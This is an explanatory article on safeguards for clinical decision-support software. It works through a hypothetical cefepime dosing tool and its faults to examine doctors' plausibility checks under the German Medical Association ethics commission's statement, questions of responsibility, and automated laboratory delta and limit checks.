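# Plausibility Checks and Risk Assessment as Safeguards for Clinical Decision-Support Systems

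## Clinical decision-support systems and how their advice reaches a patient

A clinical decision-support system (CDSS) is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient's diagnosis, treatment, prognosis or prevention. It combines medical knowledge with the patient's data and returns a recommendation or a warning, as Tschochohei, Adams and colleagues (2025) describe in *KI-gestützte klinische Entscheidungsunterstützungssysteme*. Such systems began as academic research in the 1970s, according to *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* (2025). Many are now built into electronic health records and the screens where doctors enter orders.

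Clinical decision-support systems sometimes give wrong advice, and two safeguards are meant to keep it from reaching patients. In a plausibility check, a clinician or software judges whether an output is credible for this patient. In a structured risk assessment, makers and hospitals list in advance what could go wrong and what would stop it. How much either safeguard can do depends on what kind of software produced the advice and where the error entered on the way to the patient.

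### Fixed rules, learned models and language models

Most systems in use still apply if-then rules that experts wrote. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives a typical example: when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin, the software looks up the patient's potassium and magnesium and issues an alert if either is low. Other rule-based tools calculate a dose, and Tschochohei and colleagues give antibiotic dosing as their standard example. An advantage of rule-based systems is that anyone who can read the rules can trace each result back to them. But rule sets quickly become complicated, need regular updating and accept data only in specific formats. Their alerts also tend to come at the wrong moment or miss the clinical context, a complaint repeated in *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* (2025).

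A learned model is instead built from a large number of examples that experts have labelled, such as X-ray images with and without a tumour. An algorithm searches for patterns that go with the labels, then estimates the label for a new case. In PRAIM, an observational study of breast screening with more than 460,000 mammograms, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologist. Tschochohei and colleagues report a 17.6% improvement in cancer detection, while the share of women called back for further tests stayed the same. Because the readings were not randomly assigned, some of that difference could have other causes.

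A learned model can also output a score, such as a patient's risk of a heart attack, or a ranked list. *Entscheidungsunterstützung ärztlicher Tätigkeit durch Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), a statement by the ethics commission at the German Medical Association (Zentrale Ethikkommission bei der Bundesärztekammer), mentions AMELIE, a tool that searches the medical literature and ranks gene variants by how likely they are to explain a patient's disease. AMELIE lists the studies behind its ranking. Many learned systems provide nothing comparable, and the commission points out that even their developers often cannot reconstruct how a result was produced.

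Language models are learned models too, but they accept and produce ordinary clinical text. *Improving Clinical Decision-Making in Treating Airway Diseases With an Expert System* (2026), for example, describes an expert system that runs on Google's free NotebookLM. A language model's answer can take many forms, such as a summary of the record, a note that two findings conflict, or a list of possible diagnoses. The doctor can also ask follow-up questions, which a digoxin alert does not allow.

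How well these models perform only partly determines how much they help. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) cites experiments in which a language model outperformed physicians on several diagnostic and management tasks, including blinded second opinions on emergency cases. It also cites randomised studies in which a strong model did not necessarily improve the decisions of the doctors who used it. A model's explanation of its own advice does not resolve this problem, because the explanation is also an output and may not reflect the computation that produced the advice.

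The boundaries between these types are loose. Giebel, Raszke and colleagues (2025), in *Problems and Barriers Related to the Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support*, use only two classes, systems with explicit rules and systems without, while Tschochohei and colleagues treat searchable knowledge bases as a separate type. A single product may also combine several techniques.

### From a laboratory value to an order

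Consider a man of 70 who weighs 72 kg and needs an antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys. If his kidneys work slowly, the drug accumulates, so the dose has to follow his kidney function. Doctors usually estimate that from creatinine, a waste product that muscle releases at a fairly constant rate and the kidneys filter out of the blood. The dosing tool in this example is an invented one and uses the Cockcroft-Gault formula:

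creatinine clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight (kg) / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

For this patient the formula reduces to 70 divided by the creatinine. A creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL gives about 64 mL/min, and 2.2 gives about 32.

The formula is old, and *KDIGO 2024 clinical practice guideline* (2025), a primer for pharmacists, explains that the 2024 guideline of the kidney organisation KDIGO now recommends newer equations for drug dosing. The old formula still appears on drug labels. For example, the label of the antibiotic cefepime, NDCList's *FDA Label for Cefepime Hydrochloride*, includes it on the condition that the creatinine "should represent a steady state of renal function". A tool that follows such a label uses the same formula and is subject to the same condition.

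The recommendation starts in the laboratory, which measures the creatinine and sends a number with its unit to the hospital's record system. Programs exchange such values using data standards (HL7 FHIR for patient data, DICOM for images). The tool's maker can prevent errors here by specifying exactly which inputs the tool needs. The FDA recommends that makers identify the required inputs and explain in plain language how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they must have. The hospital connects the systems, and its staff can find a mismatch by sending known test values through the connection before using it for patient care.

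The tool's maker supplies the formula that turns creatinine into clearance and the dosing rule that turns clearance into a dose. According to *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems* (2026), clinicians and developers extract rules from medical knowledge, evaluate them, and then validate them in clinical settings, usually over several rounds. This takes a lot of time from clinicians, who have little to spare. A regulator may examine the finished product before it goes on sale if the law classes it as a medical device. The hospital can also decide not to buy the tool, and it can first test the tool on the records of past patients.

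A widely accepted framework for delivering advice, the "five rights" described in *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education*, covers what the advice contains, who receives it, what form it takes, which channel carries it and when it arrives. The FDA adds that the output should show the clinician any unknowns, including missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. For the dosing tool, the screen would show the creatinine, its unit and the time of the blood sample next to the proposed dose. If the screen shows only "2 g every 8 hours", the doctor has to open the laboratory record to find out which value the tool used.

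The doctor, who has a professional duty to check the advice first, then accepts, changes or rejects the dose and signs the order. In many hospitals a pharmacist reviews the order and a nurse gives the drug, so two more people may be able to stop it.

The maker and the regulator can examine the tool across thousands of cases, but they finish most of their work before the patient arrives. The doctor knows the patient but rarely knows the code. Reports from the ward to the hospital and the maker can partly close this gap in knowledge. Greengrass proposes that these reports go through a formal review rather than alter the model directly, which seems sensible, since a clinician who objects to an output may be mistaken.

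### Terms for describing errors

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a system distinguishes patients with a condition from those without it. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the system does not flag. If 50 of 1,000 patients have a condition, a system with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% flags 40 of the 50 and misses 10. It also flags 95 of the 950 patients without the condition. Only 40 of the 135 alerts, or about 30%, are therefore correct, despite the fairly high sensitivity and specificity.

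Makers of these systems can usually raise the share of alarms that are right only by missing more patients, and vice versa. A developer whom Giebel and colleagues interviewed said that a system tuned so that its alarms are mostly right will fail to diagnose some patients.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match how often the event occurs. If a system assigns a group of patients a risk of 20%, about 20 in every 100 of them should go on to have the event. A badly calibrated system can still rank patients correctly by risk even if every risk it predicts is too high or too low. Similarly, a dosing tool can recommend doses that are consistently slightly too high or consistently slightly too low.

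Distribution shift is a difference between the patients or data on which developers built a system and those it is now used on. A consultant interviewed by Giebel and colleagues gave a typical example in which developers train a system on half of 100,000 patients, test it on the other half and get good results, but the results change with data from outside that group. The Zentrale Ethikkommission bei der Bundesärztekammer warns that sensitivity and specificity can be considerably lower for groups with too few patients in the training data.

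Simple formulas have the same problem. Cockcroft and Gault derived their formula for estimating kidney function from 249 men, of whom fewer than a quarter were over 70, according to *Comparing Actual and Rounded Serum Creatinine Concentration* (2024). Laboratory methods have also changed since then. According to *Renal Dose Adjustment in European Primary Care* (2026), using modern creatinine results in the old formula without recalibration can overestimate kidney function, particularly in elderly people and people with little muscle.

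Automation bias is a weakness of the user, which the FDA defines as the tendency of humans to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system. The FDA distinguishes two resulting errors. In an error of commission, the clinician follows incorrect advice, for example by signing an excessive antibiotic dose because the tool proposed it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared, for example by never looking at the kidney values because the tool gave no warning. Greengrass therefore stresses that a missing alert is not evidence that a diagnosis is absent. According to the FDA, time pressure makes the bias worse because it leaves too little time to consider other information.

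### Three faults in a dosing tool

Cefepime illustrates why errors in the dosing tool matter. The label groups patients by clearance: above 60 mL/min, 30 to 60, 11 to 29, and below 11. The table uses the label's most intensive schedule, which applies, for example, to patients with fever and a very low count of certain white blood cells.

| Situation | Creatinine used (mg/dL) | Clearance (mL/min) | Cefepime schedule | Daily total |
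|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value, stable kidneys | 1.1 | 64 | 2 g every 8 hours | 6 g |
| Fault A: wrong unit | 97 | 0.7 | 1 g every 24 hours | 1 g |
| Fault B: yesterday's value | 1.1 | 64 | 2 g every 8 hours | 6 g |
| Today's value in fault B | 2.2 | 32 | 2 g every 12 hours | 4 g |

In fault A, the laboratory reports creatinine in micromoles per litre, as many European laboratories do, but the tool reads the number as milligrams per decilitre. The patient's 97 micromol/L equals about 1.1 mg/dL, so his kidney function has not changed. With 97 in the formula, however, his calculated clearance falls to 0.7 mL/min, which would mean his kidneys had almost stopped working. He would then get one sixth of the daily amount he needs for a serious infection. The label does not reduce the first dose for patients with poor kidney function who are not on dialysis, so the underdosing would begin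 with the second dose.

In Fault B, the tool uses a correct but outdated creatinine result. The value was 1.1 yesterday and is 2.2 today, so the tool proposes 6 g of cefepime a day instead of the 4 g that today's result calls for. Too much cefepime can cause confusion, seizures and coma. According to the label, most such cases occurred in patients with impaired kidneys who did not receive a properly adjusted dose. In a 2012 safety notice, the FDA told health professionals to adjust the dose when creatinine clearance is 60 mL/min or less. This patient's estimated clearance fell below that threshold between yesterday's result and today's.

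Even today's value is unreliable, because the formula's central assumption is that creatinine is stable, and here it has doubled within a day. While the level is still rising, the true clearance is probably below 32. If it is below 30, the recommended cefepime dose would halve again, to 2 g a day. But according to *Antimicrobial Pharmacokinetic and Pharmacodynamic Considerations in Special Populations* (2026), reducing the dose too soon can leave a patient undertreated in the critical early phase of an infection.

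Fault C is an error in the tool's own calculation. All the data are correct and current, but the tool calculates a dose about 12% too low for one group of patients. A patient in this group who needs 4 g a day gets about 3.5 g, and the error affects every patient in the group until the maker corrects the tool.

A common prescribing habit could produce a fault of this size. Prescribers in many institutions round a creatinine below 1 mg/dL up to 1 in elderly patients, because low muscle mass can make the kidneys look healthier than they are. If a programmer builds this rounding into the software, the estimated clearance of a muscular 70-year-old man with a true creatinine of 0.88 mg/dL falls by 12%, from about 80 to 70 mL/min. Both figures fall in the top band on the cefepime label, so his dose would not change. But fault C assumes a tool that scales the dose in proportion to clearance, which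 would cut his dose by the full 12%.

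## What a plausibility check is and why doctors are asked to make one

In June 2021 the Zentrale Ethikkommission bei der Bundesärztekammer (ZEKO) unanimously adopted its statement on artificial intelligence as decision support. According to ZEKO, doctors who use such a system must at least check its recommendations for plausibility, and they must check more carefully when they are less able to trace how a recommendation arose.

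ZEKO writes in the ethical part of its statement that doctors have to carry out plausibility checks, in the legal part that they must, and in the closing recommendations only that they should. The legal part is stricter about less transparent systems, whose advice doctors should examine more carefully for "Plausibilität und Richtigkeit" (plausibility and correctness). Correctness is a much higher standard than plausibility, and ZEKO defines neither word.

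ZEKO cites a 2011 article by Jochen Taupitz on medical information technology and liability as its source for the legal duty. Taupitz chaired the commission when the statement appeared. The duty therefore predates most of the machine-learning models ZEKO now applies it to. The statement is not a law, and whether a court would hold a doctor liable for missing an error is a separate question.

### What the check consists of

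A plausibility check is a judgement about whether a system's output is credible, given what else the doctor knows about the patient and about medicine. The doctor needs other information to compare the output with, and some idea of how large a mismatch to tolerate. If the mismatch is too large, the doctor holds the output back and looks for the reason. Otherwise, the doctor can use the output, but has learned only that nothing they looked at counts against it.

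A plausibility check is much less than verifying that the output is correct. For the 70-year-old on cefepime whose creatinine has doubled within a day, the formula leads to a dose of 4 g a day, but his true clearance may be low enough to require 2 g. A careful doctor could find either dose plausible, although they cannot both be right. To choose between them, the doctor would need a better measurement, such as a timed urine collection or the drug's level in the blood.

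Some outputs cannot be checked even by waiting for the outcome. ZEKO describes a system, trained on the outcomes of cancer patients, that gives a patient a poor prognosis. The doctors then choose palliative instead of curative treatment, and the patient's death seems to confirm the prediction.

A doctor can also check an output without understanding the model that produced it. ZEKO does not expect doctors to understand the algorithms, but it does expect them to know how to use, monitor and maintain the system and what its limits are, as far as this is possible and reasonable. They must call in technical experts if they lack the necessary knowledge. Understanding the model is no substitute for checking its output. A doctor who knows the Cockcroft-Gault formula, for example, may still not notice that the creatinine value used in it is a day old.

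A colleague giving a second opinion starts from the patient and works out an answer from the history, findings and test results, ideally before hearing what the tool proposed. In a plausibility check, the doctor starts from the tool's answer and decides only whether to accept it. This is quicker, but it gives the doctor no alternative answer if the tool's is wrong.

ZEKO points out that agreement between a doctor and a system does not show that a treatment is right, because both can be wrong. A doctor who disagrees with the system is not necessarily treating the patient wrongly either. To find out which treatment is better, researchers would have to compare how patients fare under each, which they rarely do when they compare a system's recommendations with doctors' choices.

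*Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* (Réa-Neto and Vieira, 2026) explains why agreement between a doctor and a language model is weak evidence that a conclusion is correct. The doctor and the model usually work from the same record, with the same gaps and assumptions. Agreement should therefore raise the doctor's confidence only if the conclusion has also passed a separate test against physiology and probability.

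### What the doctor can compare an output with

Réa-Neto and Vieira propose working rules for intensive care, which they say nobody has validated yet. Under these rules, a doctor facing a high-risk decision should form a view of the problem before consulting the system. The doctor should then reject any output that makes no physiological sense, ignores a critical gap in the data or conflicts with findings at the bedside. The doctor should also check treatment advice against a reliable source before anyone acts on it.

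The table shows such comparisons for fault B, in which the dosing tool uses yesterday's creatinine of 1.1 instead of today's 2.2. The tool calculates a clearance of 64 mL/min and proposes 6 g of cefepime a day.

| Comparison | What the doctor looks at | Result in fault B |
|---|---|---|
| Chart data | The latest creatinine and the time of the blood sample | Exposes the fault if today's result is in the record and the doctor opens it |
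| Bedside findings | Urine output, swelling, alertness | May raise suspicion, but some patients lose kidney function and still pass normal amounts of urine |
| Physiology | Whether a clearance of 64 mL/min makes sense for this man | Looks normal for his age, although a severe infection is a reason to doubt a day-old value |
| Guidelines and drug label | The recommended schedule for a clearance of 64 mL/min | Matches exactly and so reassures the doctor wrongly |
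| The doctor's own prior judgement | The dose the doctor would have chosen | Exposes the fault only if the doctor already knows that the kidneys have got worse |

Fault B shows that a comparison helps only if it brings in information that the tool did not have. Checking the label adds none, because the doctor looks up the schedule for a clearance that is already wrong. The doctor's own judgement may add none either. A doctor who last looked at the results on yesterday's ward round remembers a creatinine of 1.1 and expects the same full dose that the tool recommends. This is a shared error, which the system and the checker both make because they rely on the same faulty data or assumption.

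The comparisons also build on one another. Once the doctor has found today's 2.2 in the chart, they can use physiology to tell that even the corrected clearance is probably too high. The doctor might have checked the chart because of the bedside findings. A doctor who stops after one comparison, particularly the one with the label, can therefore become more confident in a wrong dose.

### The argument for checking opaque systems more strictly

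ZEKO gives its reasons for the duty in two different places. Put together, with the steps that it leaves unstated, they form this argument:

1. A learned model's recommendations rest on correlations in past data. A correlation need not reflect a cause, so a recommendation can be wrong for the patient at hand.
2. The doctor remains responsible for the whole decision and so needs grounds of their own for acting on a recommendation.
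3. If the doctor can trace how the recommendation arose, they can find some errors by following the steps.
4. In an opaque system the doctor cannot follow the steps, so these errors stay hidden.
5. The doctor can still find errors by comparing the output with other knowledge.
6. The less a doctor can trace, therefore, the more they should compare.

Correlation is a reason to check any system that relies on it, whether or not the doctor can see how the system works. The Cockcroft-Gault formula, for example, is a statistical fit to data from past patients, even though anyone can follow its arithmetic.

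Doctors can also find some faults by tracing the steps of a rule-based tool. For example, a doctor may see that the software applied the adult rule to a child. In fault B, though, every step of the calculation is visible and correct, so the doctor can find the fault only by tracing the creatinine value back to the time of the blood sample.

The last step is the weakest, because it relies on comparison to find the errors that tracing would have found. Comparison can catch some of them, such as a clearance of 0.7 mL/min in a man with healthy kidneys, which looks wrong however the software calculated it. But if a model has learned a slight bias against a small group of patients, each of its outputs may look ordinary, and more careful comparison will not reveal the bias.

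An opaque model can also be reliable. One that has done well in controlled trials may make fewer errors than a readable set of rules that nobody has updated for years. A doctor with two minutes to spare should arguably use them to check the advice that is most likely to be wrong and would do the most harm. ZEKO leaves some room for this, since it writes elsewhere that the care required also depends on a system's safety, use and stage of development.

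ZEKO distinguishes two kinds of opacity. Contingent opacity means that the user happens not to understand how a device works, which is true of much hospital equipment. Absolute opacity arises because a machine can consider correlations among more variables than a human brain can handle. ZEKO leaves open whether more investment could overcome absolute opacity or whether some will always remain. It also mentions trade secrets as a cause of missing transparency. Makers could remove that cause by disclosing more, and when they choose not to, doctors have to do the extra checking.

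### Whether a doctor can check what they cannot see into

One objection to ZEKO's rule is that it asks for the most careful check where the doctor has the least information to base it on. A doctor who doubts a colleague's advice can ask for the reasons and examine them, but an opaque system offers none. In *Clinical Decision Support Systems at the Intersection of Technology and Ethics*, Ziethmann, Elia and colleagues (2025) raise a related doubt about whether doctors keep their full autonomy if they can evaluate a recommendation but cannot interpret it. They also criticise ZEKO for never specifying what doctors must understand.

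Doctors can make most of the comparisons in the table without knowing the system's reasons. They compare the dose with the chart, the patient and the label, and could do the same if the dose came from an opaque model instead of a formula. Ziethmann and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of doctors who used an early-warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Knowing the model's inner workings mattered less to these doctors than their own experience with it and that of trusted colleagues. They formed their own ideas of how to judge the system as they used it.

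This answer meets the objection much better for doses than for risk scores and prognoses. A doctor can check a dose against the drug's label and a current laboratory value. If a system predicts that a patient has a 40% risk of losing a transplanted kidney within 90 days, the doctor has almost nothing similar to check it against. No guideline gives the right figure for this patient, and the outcome may not be known for three months. The doctor can still check the inputs and rule out obvious errors, such as a high risk calculated from another patient's record. But the doctor can compare the number itself only with their own estimate, which may be worse than the system's.

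Explanations added to an opaque model might fill some of this gap. Ziethmann and colleagues describe methods that analyse a model after training, for example to show which regions of an image influenced its result. Trials would need to test whether doctors who see such explanations notice more errors.

### How transplant doctors used a test system

*Nothing works without the doctor* (Samhammer, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with seven senior and seven junior doctors who care for kidney transplant patients at a Berlin hospital. The interviews show how doctors behave when they have only a risk score. Beforehand, the doctors had tried an experimental system built on data from about 1,500 patients. They estimated patients' risk of rejecting or losing the transplant within 90 days, first without the system's prediction and then with it.

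Some doctors started from the prediction. One said it saved her work and gave her a direction to think in, which her own research then "actually always" confirmed. She described herself as professionally suspicious, but a doctor who looks for evidence after seeing the prediction may mainly find evidence that supports it. Réa-Neto and Vieira call this danger algorithmic anchoring, in which the first output shapes all later reasoning.

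A large proportion of the doctors worked in the opposite order, making their own full assessment first and then using the prediction to question it. One explained that otherwise "one becomes so lazy in thinking". This order keeps the doctor's judgement independent, so that it can be compared with the prediction, and Réa-Neto and Vieira recommend it for high-risk decisions. The same doctor's account shows that it also takes longer, so the system saves less time than it was supposed to.

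The doctors became less distrustful when the prediction matched their own view, although agreement is weak evidence. When it differed, most questioned their own assessment, which is probably the best use of a disagreement. But some went straight back to their own view if they could not understand why the system differed. One doctor said of such a prediction, "if I found it completely absurd, then I simply ignored it". She judged the output implausible but, by her own account, did not find out whether she or the system had missed something.

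These recollections come from 14 doctors at one hospital, interviewed after an experiment in which no patient's treatment depended on the answer. Samhammer and colleagues add that the experiment may have influenced the doctors' attitudes. The interviews are good evidence that doctors use the same system in quite different ways, but much weaker evidence of how common each way is.

### Advice that is better than the doctor's but looks odd

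The doctor who ignored "absurd" predictions illustrates another objection to ZEKO's rule. Suppose a system is better than the doctor at some task. It can improve care only when the two disagree, which is also when its advice is most likely to look odd to the doctor. If the doctor rejects whatever looks odd, the patient loses the benefit of the system.

The Berlin experiment is at least consistent with this. Samhammer and colleagues report accuracy as an AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the event receives a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The system reached 0.83 for rejection and 0.95 for transplant loss in internal validation. The doctors scored about 0.64 and 0.63 for rejection in the two rounds, and about 0.81 and 0.78 for transplant loss, so having the predictions did not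 improve their estimates.

The doctors may have rejected good advice, but there are other possible explanations. Their predictions were in line with the system's, which suggests that they did not simply ignore it, and systems often score higher in internal validation than elsewhere. But doctors do turn down acceptable advice in other settings. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors in a simulated intensive care ward stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and also 29% of safe ones.

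According to ZEKO's statement, a doctor may breach their duty by not using a system that evidence shows is superior to the conventional method. This applies only if the system is essentially undisputed scientifically, the great majority of experts support it, and its cost is reasonable for the doctor. A doctor could then have a duty to use a system because its judgement is better than their own, while still having to rely on their own judgement to check its advice.

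Accepting odd advice can also harm patients. ZEKO warns that a system may pick up possible signs of a disease that is very unlikely or implausible in that patient. To be safe, a doctor may then order an invasive test or treatment that the patient does not need.

Réa-Neto and Vieira give an example of a better response to odd advice. A 74-year-old woman with a weakened immune system has been on a ventilator for ten days with COVID-19 pneumonia, and her blood oxygen stays low despite treatment. The team suspects a blood clot in the lungs, based on a blood test and a heart ultrasound. A language model adds two rarer possibilities, air in the blood vessels and fragments of a tumour.

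The team checks the record for what would have to be true for each possible cause. Air could have entered through a recently moved catheter, an opening in the ventilator circuit or a chest procedure, but she has had none of these. She has no known cancer, and her scans show no sign of tumour fragments. The team therefore treats the suspected clot as planned and documents that the model's matching output does not independently confirm it.

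The odd suggestions turned out to have no support, but the team would have followed up a good one in the same way. These doctors treated an odd output as a reason to look something up, and rejected it only when the facts contradicted it. Réa-Neto and Vieira propose similar rules, in which differing from the doctor's first choice is not by itself a ground for rejection. Physiological implausibility is a ground, but it needs some caution because a model may find a real association whose mechanism nobody has yet discovered.

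### A veto on gross error

The usual response to both objections is to narrow the check. On this view, the doctor stops an output only if it plainly contradicts something firmly established, for example if it gives a dose for a drug to which the patient is allergic. The doctor accepts all other outputs without trying to improve on them, and the evidence collected before the hospital introduced the system has to justify relying on them.

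If a doctor checks only for gross contradictions, the system's opacity matters less, because the doctor can spot them without knowing how the system reached its output. Better advice that is merely surprising also passes the check. The number of correct outputs the doctor still discards depends partly on how rare real errors are.

Tretter, Samhammer and Dabrock (2023), in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Medizin*, give a general reason for relying on earlier testing. Nobody would board an aeroplane without trusting that engineers had designed it properly and mechanics had built it carefully. Without such trust, people would have to monitor every technical system and test everyone involved, which no individual has the time or expertise to do. A doctor on a ward round is in a similar position with software, but needs evidence comparable to the long record of safe flights that passengers can rely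 on.

That evidence has often been missing. ZEKO cites a 2019 meta-analysis of studies that compared doctors with learned models in reading medical images. Of more than 20,000 studies, only a very small share had validated their results on outside data. The figure is several years old and covers only imaging, but it gives hospitals reason not to assume that a system has been validated this way. ZEKO recommends systematic evaluation before routine use, above all in controlled clinical studies.

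Even excellent validation would not prevent fault B. The dosing tool may still receive yesterday's creatinine on one ward today, even if it performed perfectly in every test. The result does not look like a gross error, because 6 g a day is a standard dose on the label. A veto that covers only the proposed dose would not catch it, so the doctor also has to check the inputs, or at least the few on which the advice depends most.

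The narrow veto also fits poorly with ZEKO's demand for stricter checks on opaque systems, and with its mention of correctness. The veto can be reconciled with ZEKO's position if a stricter check means consulting more sources rather than rejecting more outputs. The doctor would check an opaque system's output against the chart, the patient and the guideline, whereas a glance at the chart might be enough for a simple calculator. The grounds for a veto would be the same in both cases. This interpretation goes beyond what ZEKO wrote, but it preserves the duty to check without making doctors reject good advice.

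### Who is responsible for the rest

If doctors are to stop only gross errors, others have to prevent the rest. ZEKO accepts this in principle and insists that the whole burden must not fall on individual doctors. It assigns duties on three levels: doctors, then hospitals and manufacturers, then legislators and medical societies. Ziethmann and colleagues checked who was supposed to carry out each duty.

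The doctor's duties include acquiring digital skills, knowing the problems of decision-support systems, checking the plausibility of their recommendations, and taking responsibility for the entire diagnostic and treatment decision. The hospital has to choose suitable systems and train its staff. No one is named as responsible for four other duties: maintaining the systems and protecting them from misuse, certifying and auditing them, researching how to make them explainable, and teaching digital skills in medical training.

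Ziethmann and colleagues suggest who could be responsible for each of the four. Makers could maintain and protect the systems, officially designated bodies would approve them, makers and research institutions would work together on explainability, and applied researchers and providers of continuing education would take care of the digital skills. But their reading may be slightly too generous to ZEKO on maintenance, because the legal part of ZEKO's statement tells doctors to learn how to monitor and maintain the system and to make sure that their staff are trained to do so. This duty, too, therefore falls partly on doctors.

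They also object that "manufacturer" is too coarse a word for everyone who builds such a system. They divide its life into stages:

- collecting and preparing the data
- processing the data and training the algorithm
- evaluating and explaining the algorithm
- developing the software around it
- quality control
- use in the clinic
- improvement with new data

They want people to settle who is responsible for what at each stage, and by which criteria. They call this multi-actor responsibility, an idea they take from the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat).

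The division is useful because different faults arise at different stages. A programmer can build a rounding error into a dosing tool during development, while a wrong unit can be introduced when a hospital connects the tool to its laboratory. But Ziethmann and colleagues list only the tasks of each stage and do not assign them to anyone, so their proposal also lacks the precision they find missing in ZEKO. They also compare ZEKO's plausibility requirement to the clinical studies that European device law requires of manufacturers. Those studies test how a product performs across many patients, but they cannot show whether the creatinine value used to calculate a particular patient's dose is out of date.

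Under ZEKO's rules, the doctor has to notice that a blood result is out of date. The doctor can see this at a glance only if the maker has designed the screen to show when the blood sample was taken and the hospital's connection to the laboratory supplies that time. ZEKO does not specifically assign these tasks to the maker or the hospital.

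## Plausibility checks built into the software

Software can make some of the doctor's comparisons before anyone sees the output. An automated plausibility check flags or blocks inputs or outputs that lie outside set limits or conflict with other data. Medical laboratories have used such checks the longest, and the creatinine value in the dosing example would normally pass through several before it reached the hospital's record system.

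### How a laboratory checks its own results

*The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time for clinical chemistry* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes a laboratory that runs about 270,000 tests a month for a Turkish university hospital. Its software releases a result without human review if the result breaks none of the rules. Otherwise, it sends the result to a specialist and identifies the rule it broke. The software released 71% of test results without review, but only 21% of sample tubes, presumably because one result that breaks a rule is enough to send a tube to the specialist.

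A limit check compares a result with a fixed range. The Turkish laboratory mostly uses the normal range for the test, widened by the measurement error that quality standards allow. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025) lists options for Croatian laboratories, from the normal range to everything the analyser can measure. Widening the range sends fewer correct results to the specialist but lets more errors through.

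A consistency check compares results from the same patient that should fit together. Direct bilirubin, for example, is part of total bilirubin and cannot exceed it. A very high potassium together with a low calcium suggests that EDTA, an additive in some sample tubes, has contaminated the blood. Some faults in the analyser or sample disturb the relations between results without producing extreme values, as *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* explains, so a limit check would miss them.

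A delta check compares a result with the same patient's previous one. Laboratories first used it in the 1970s, largely to find samples that staff had mixed up, according to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*. The difficulty is deciding how large a change has to be before it counts. Creatinine varies a little from one sample to the next even in a healthy person, and the analyser adds some imprecision of its own. The usual limit, the reference change value (RCV), allows for both:

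RCV = 1.96 × √2 × √(CVa² + CVi²)

CVa is the analytical variation and CVi the variation within a person, each given as a standard deviation in percent of the mean. The last square root combines them into the total variation of a single result. The factor √2 accounts for the check comparing two results, each with its own variation. With the factor 1.96, about 95% of differences fall within the limit while the patient's condition is stable.

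With an illustrative CVa of 2% and CVi of 5%, the last root is about 5.4% and the RCV is about 15%. A rise in creatinine from 1.1 to 2.2 mg/dL is a 100% change, well above the RCV, so the check flags it. The Turkish laboratory uses a limit of 17.9% for creatinine and looks back 90 days for a previous result.

A laboratory that wants fewer false alarms can replace 1.96 with 2.58, which covers 99% of differences. Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Moving percentage of failed delta checks*, used 2.58 at another Turkish hospital and arrived at a limit of 19%. In theory, no more than 1% of results from stable patients should fail at that limit. In a week of real data, 17% of all results and 21% of inpatient results failed, although the team had added no errors and checked the analysers every two hours. Many of these patients were probably not stable.

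Sample mix-ups are much rarer. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* gives a rate of about 1 in 1,000 samples and describes it as an underestimate. Of 10,000 results, about 1,700 would fail the delta check and about 10 would come from the wrong patient. Even if the check caught all 10, fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags would indicate a mix-up. Some of the other flags are still useful, since a doctor needs to know about a real doubling of creatinine.

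### What these checks do with the three faults

In fault A, the laboratory's result is correct and passes the laboratory's checks. The dosing tool then misreads 97 micromol/L as 97 mg/dL, so it needs its own limit check. Only about 2% of the creatinine results in Yilmaz and colleagues' data were above 4.1 mg/dL. An upper limit of, say, 30 mg/dL would accept results from patients with severe kidney failure and still reject a value of 97. A limit on the proposed dose would not catch the error, because 1 g a day is a standard dose on the label.

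Fault B is harder to catch. The laboratory's delta check flags today's 2.2, but the flag goes to a laboratory specialist while the dosing tool keeps using yesterday's 1.1. If the laboratory holds the new result for review, the old one may remain the latest value in the record for a while. The tool can run its own delta check only if it receives both values.

A check on the age of the data needs only the time of the blood sample. The tool could, for example, refuse to calculate a dose for a severely ill patient from a creatinine result more than 12 hours old. This would expose fault B if yesterday's sample was older than that, but it would also block the calculation for many patients whose kidney function had not changed.

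Fault C passes all of these checks. The creatinine is current, normal for the patient and consistent with his last result. A cefepime dose of 3.5 g a day instead of 4 g is not extreme, and it does not change abruptly from day to day because the tool makes the same error every time.

Software can detect a small, constant error by pooling results from many patients. Yilmaz and colleagues counted how many of the last 20 patients had failed the delta check, setting rises against falls. When they raised every creatinine result in their data by 15%, the method triggered an alarm after a median of 34 patients, or 18 minutes. A 15% reduction triggered it after 29 patients. The method missed 4 of 110 altered batches of results and gave a false alarm in 8 of 55 unaltered ones. It works because the patients' earlier results do not contain the error. It might therefore reveal fault C if a software update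 introduced the fault, but probably not if the tool had calculated wrongly from the start.

### Dose limits and guideline rules

A dose limit works the same way whether a formula, a language model or a doctor proposed the dose. Infusion pumps have produced a lot of data on these limits. A hard limit makes the user reprogram the pump or leave the dose-checking software, while a soft limit shows a warning that the user can dismiss. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions and found that users dismissed 92.9% of soft-limit alerts. The data date from 2014 to 2020, and the researchers work for Baxter, which makes the pumps. The main weakness of dose limits is that they let through any ordinary dose, even one that is wrong for the patient, as in faults A and B.

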